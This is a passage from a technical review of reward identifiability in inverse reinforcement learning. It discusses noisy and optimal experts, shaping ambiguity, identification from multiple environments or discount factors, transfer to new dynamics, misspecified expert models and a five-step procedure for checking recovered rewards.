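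The null space is trivial here, but the cone is still 158 degrees wide because the test finds only the directions in which the weights can move without limit both ways. An expert who always acts optimally reveals the signs of the advantages, and many weight vectors produce the same signs.

### Experts who sometimes err

An expert who occasionally picks a worse action reveals how much worse it is. Cao and colleagues assume that

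π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ),

so the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value. This is the model behind maximum causal entropy, where the expert's values include a bonus for randomness. The temperature λ sets the size of that bonus. Taking logarithms for two actions gives

λ log(π(right|s)/π(left|s)) = Q(s,right) − Q(s,left).

Each inequality becomes an equation that is still linear in the weights, because the bonus depends only on λ and the observed policy. The researcher can therefore compute the bonus separately.

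Suppose an expert on the interval goes right 73% of the time in every state, so the log-odds of going right are 1 everywhere. A non-zero w_2 would make the log-odds vary with s, so w_2 must be 0. The advantage of going right under the reward w_1s is w_1/3, so w_1 = 3λ and the cone shrinks to a single direction.

This extra information comes entirely from the expert's mistakes, which is a practical weakness. If w_1 were 30λ, the expert would go left about once in 22,000 decisions, and a researcher with 1,000 recorded decisions would probably see no mistakes. The estimate would then have no upper limit.

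If the reward can depend on the action, even exact action probabilities are not enough. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v of the state,

λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′) | s, a]

is a reward that produces the observed policy, and that no other rewards do. With n states, this leaves n free numbers.

Setting v to zero leaves λ log π. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) use this as a "pseudo-reward" in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. It is just a transformation of the behaviour, but it gives the correct difference in value between any two policies in the same environment, because shaping adds the same amount to both values. Comparing policies in that environment therefore doesn't require the true reward.

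Van der Laan and colleagues select a single reward by fixing its average under a reference policy in each state. For example, a researcher might set the reward for doing nothing to zero. The resulting reward is unique, but it equals the true reward only if the assumed averages are correct.

Cao and colleagues also work out a case in which the state s and the action are real numbers, the dynamics are linear with Gaussian noise, and the reward is quadratic in both. Apart from a constant, one expert's behaviour leaves two numbers undetermined, the coefficients of s and s² in the value function. In their formula for the linear term, γμ_s + 1 should be γμ_s − 1, where μ_s is the effect of the current state on the next. They conclude that a second expert with a different discount factor determines the reward up to a constant, which still holds provided that the action affects the average next state.

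The same analysis can test whether the reward depends only on the state. If the noise has a fixed size, a state-only reward is possible only when the expert's average action completely cancels the effect of the current state. A driver who corrects 80% of every offset from the centre of the lane fails this test, so within this model the driver's reward must also depend on the steering.

### A second environment or discount factor

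Shaping terms depend on the transitions and on γ, so a second environment can reveal them. With γ = 0.9 on the interval, cos 4πs − ½ cos 2πs no longer cancels, and it affects which action is better. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), two environments are not enough if shaping the reward with one potential in the first and a different potential in the second gives the same result.

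Cao and colleagues added a second policy to their 10-state problem, for the same reward but with a discount factor of 0.25 instead of 0.95. With both policies, the fits recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned the condition into a test that a computer can run. Each expert has an unknown value function with n entries, and the two experts' action probabilities give linear equations for the 2n unknowns. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2n − 1. On a grid with 100 states, two experts were enough if they faced different amounts of random movement, or if they shared an environment but had different discount factors.

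These results assume experts who err in the way described above. For an expert who is always optimal, a second environment only adds inequalities, and how much they help depends on the behaviour. On the interval with a general discount factor, going right from s = 0 is optimal for an expert who goes right everywhere else if

(4 − γ)w_1 + (2 + γ)w_2 ≥ 0.

For the true weights (−1, 1.5), this requires γ ≥ 0.4. An expert with the same reward but γ = 0.1 would stay at 0. A researcher who saw this could shrink the feasible cone from 158 degrees to about 7, and under every remaining reward, staying at 0 is better than staying at 1/2. If this expert went right everywhere instead, the researcher could rule out only about 7 degrees of the cone.

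Researchers should therefore choose environments in which the remaining candidate rewards predict different actions. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can set any transitions can recover the reward, up to scale and a constant, in a logarithmic number of experiments. If the experimenter can only choose from a fixed list of environments, choosing each one greedily is close to optimal. Amin and Singh's method never rules out a constant reward.

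Some ambiguity remains in every environment. Rolland and colleagues consider exogenous variables, such as the weather, which evolve independently of the agent and of the other variables. A driver's actions do not affect any reward the driver gets for sunshine, so observing any number of experts cannot reveal it.

Choosing a basis can remove this ambiguity by assumption. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies exogenously. With 400 states, the model failed the rank test, reaching a rank of 552 instead of the required 799. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three features (sales, existing capital and investment), the test succeeded and they recovered the true weights (1, 1, −1) exactly. No combination of these features depends on productivity alone, so the restriction excluded the invisible rewards. If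 the firm's true reward had included a term that depended only on productivity, the method would have missed it.

### Transfer to new dynamics

One reason to recover a reward is to predict behaviour when the environment changes. Kamoutsi and colleagues argue that a copied policy represents preferences less robustly than a reward does, because the policy depends heavily on the dynamics. But a reward that fits only one environment can also fail when the dynamics change.

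A reward can transfer even if it isn't identifiable. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits two experts also gives an optimal policy in a third environment exactly when observing an expert there would not narrow the set of rewards further. They also give a rank test for this condition.

One test used a grid where wind pushes the agent in a random direction. The wind is exogenous, so the reward can't be identified. The reward recovered from four experts, each facing a different distribution of winds, was still wrong, but it produced an optimal policy under winds that none of the experts had faced. In the investment model, observing two experts with productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04 was enough to predict behaviour with shocks of size 0.6.

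These tests cover changes in the transitions and the discount factor for a known, finite set of states and actions. The choice between staying at 0 and staying at 1/2 on the interval is a larger change, because neither original action lets the agent stay at 1/2.

### Assumptions about the reward

Researchers who can observe only one environment can narrow the set of possible rewards by making further assumptions. Shehab and colleagues consider rewards that vary over time and look for one with the fewest switches. Their algorithm works backwards from the end, extending each period for as long as a constant reward can explain the behaviour, then starting a new period. They prove that this gives the fewest possible switches and takes polynomial time. However, several rewards may have the same number of switches, and the algorithm can pick any reward that fits a period.

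They also look for the reward that needs the fewest features, without choosing the features in advance. This amounts to minimising the rank of a matrix, and they solve an easier convex version of that problem. On the interval, a preference for few features wouldn't identify the true reward, −s + 1.5s², because it needs two features, while either s or s² alone explains the expert's behaviour.

Data from imperfect demonstrators can be more informative. Kim and colleagues, for example, use limits on a demonstrator's loss. To apply such a limit to the interval, we reset the scale so that R(0) = 0 and R(1) = 1, which makes the true weights (−2, 3). Suppose we know that a second demonstrator, who stays at 0, loses at most 0.1 compared with always going right. The loss is (10 + 4w_1)/21, so w_1 can be at most −1.975. The width of its range shrinks from 5.25 to about 0.53.

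The true loss is 0.095. A limit of 0.05 would have excluded the true weights, but other weights would still have satisfied it, so the output would not have shown that the limit was too low.

### Wrong models of the expert

If experts err in the way Cao and colleagues assume, a wrong temperature λ only rescales the recovered weights, because doubling both λ and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged. Van der Laan and colleagues set λ to 1 for this reason.

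A wrong discount factor can change the direction of the recovered weights. Suppose the researcher observes the original expert, who has γ = 0.5, but assumes γ = 0.1. The constraint at s = 0 is then 3.9w_1 + 2.1w_2 ≥ 0. For the true weights, the left side is −0.75, so the method excludes them.

Treating a noisy expert as perfectly optimal is worse. The expert who goes right 73% of the time takes both actions in every state. If every observed action has to be optimal, both actions must be equally good in every state, and only the zero reward satisfies that.

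Cao and colleagues point out that when transitions are random, fitting the usual maximum entropy formula for path probabilities in effect treats the expert as ignoring later rewards. The fitted reward may then combine the expert's immediate reward with the value of future states, which would make it unreliable under new dynamics.

More or better data may not correct a wrong model. Kim and colleagues studied a maximum entropy method that gives each demonstrator its own noise level, and a method that learns from rankings of demonstrators. For each method, they constructed datasets that make their own error bound as small as desired. Under the reward that the method estimates from these datasets, the truly optimal policy still falls short of optimal by at least a fixed amount. They explain that likelihood methods tend to assign high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, including their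 habitual mistakes.

### A checking procedure

Five checks expose most of these failures. The cheapest comes first.

1. Test the optimality constraints at fresh states, including some that the expert rarely visits. Violations that appear only there mean that the program tested too few states or the wrong ones.

2. Solve the control problem under the recovered reward. If the best policy earns more than the expert, the expert is not optimal, and the one-step tests missed a violation. If the returns are equal but the actions differ, the reward leaves ties and doesn't fully explain the behaviour. Comparing returns alone would miss this.

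3. Remove the null space, fix the scale, and find the minimum and maximum of each weight over the feasible set. This takes 2k linear programs. A wide range means that the selection rule chose the weight, not the behaviour. If no useful weights satisfy every constraint, allow the smallest total violation that the basis can achieve at that scale.

4. Refit with a different basis and a different selection rule. Compare the rewards after rescaling them to run from 0 to 1, since the weights depend on the units of the basis functions. If a larger basis removes violations, the first was too limited. If the violations stay the same but the reward changes shape, the data don't determine that shape.

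5. Predict what the expert will do under changed dynamics, then observe it. A wrong prediction means either that the recovered reward fitted only the original environment or that the model of the expert is wrong.

Recordings can't replace the fresh states in the first check. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, inferred forbidden cells on a 6 × 6 grid from 20 recorded paths by two types of expert. The method correctly marked the water cells that nobody could enter, but it also marked several ordinary cells that no expert had happened to visit.

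Agreement between the two rules in the fourth check is only weak evidence that they have recovered the true reward. On the interval, the fixed-margin rule gives the reward 1.5s and Ng and Russell's program gives s + s². Both rewards increase from s = 0 to s = 1, but the true reward −s + 1.5s² falls until s = 1/3. The two rules agree because both favour rewards that give the expert a large advantage.

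Only the fifth check can show that the recovered weights are wrong when they explain the original behaviour perfectly. If the expert isn't available under the new dynamics, the researcher can still compute the range of the difference in value between two plans over the feasible set. With R(0) = 0 and R(1) = 1, the value of staying at 1/2 minus the value of staying at 0 ranges from −0.75 to 1.88, so the demonstrations don't determine which is better. Staying at 1 is worth between 0.12 and 2.75 more than staying at 1/2, so an agent can safely choose 1 over 1/2 without knowing the weights.
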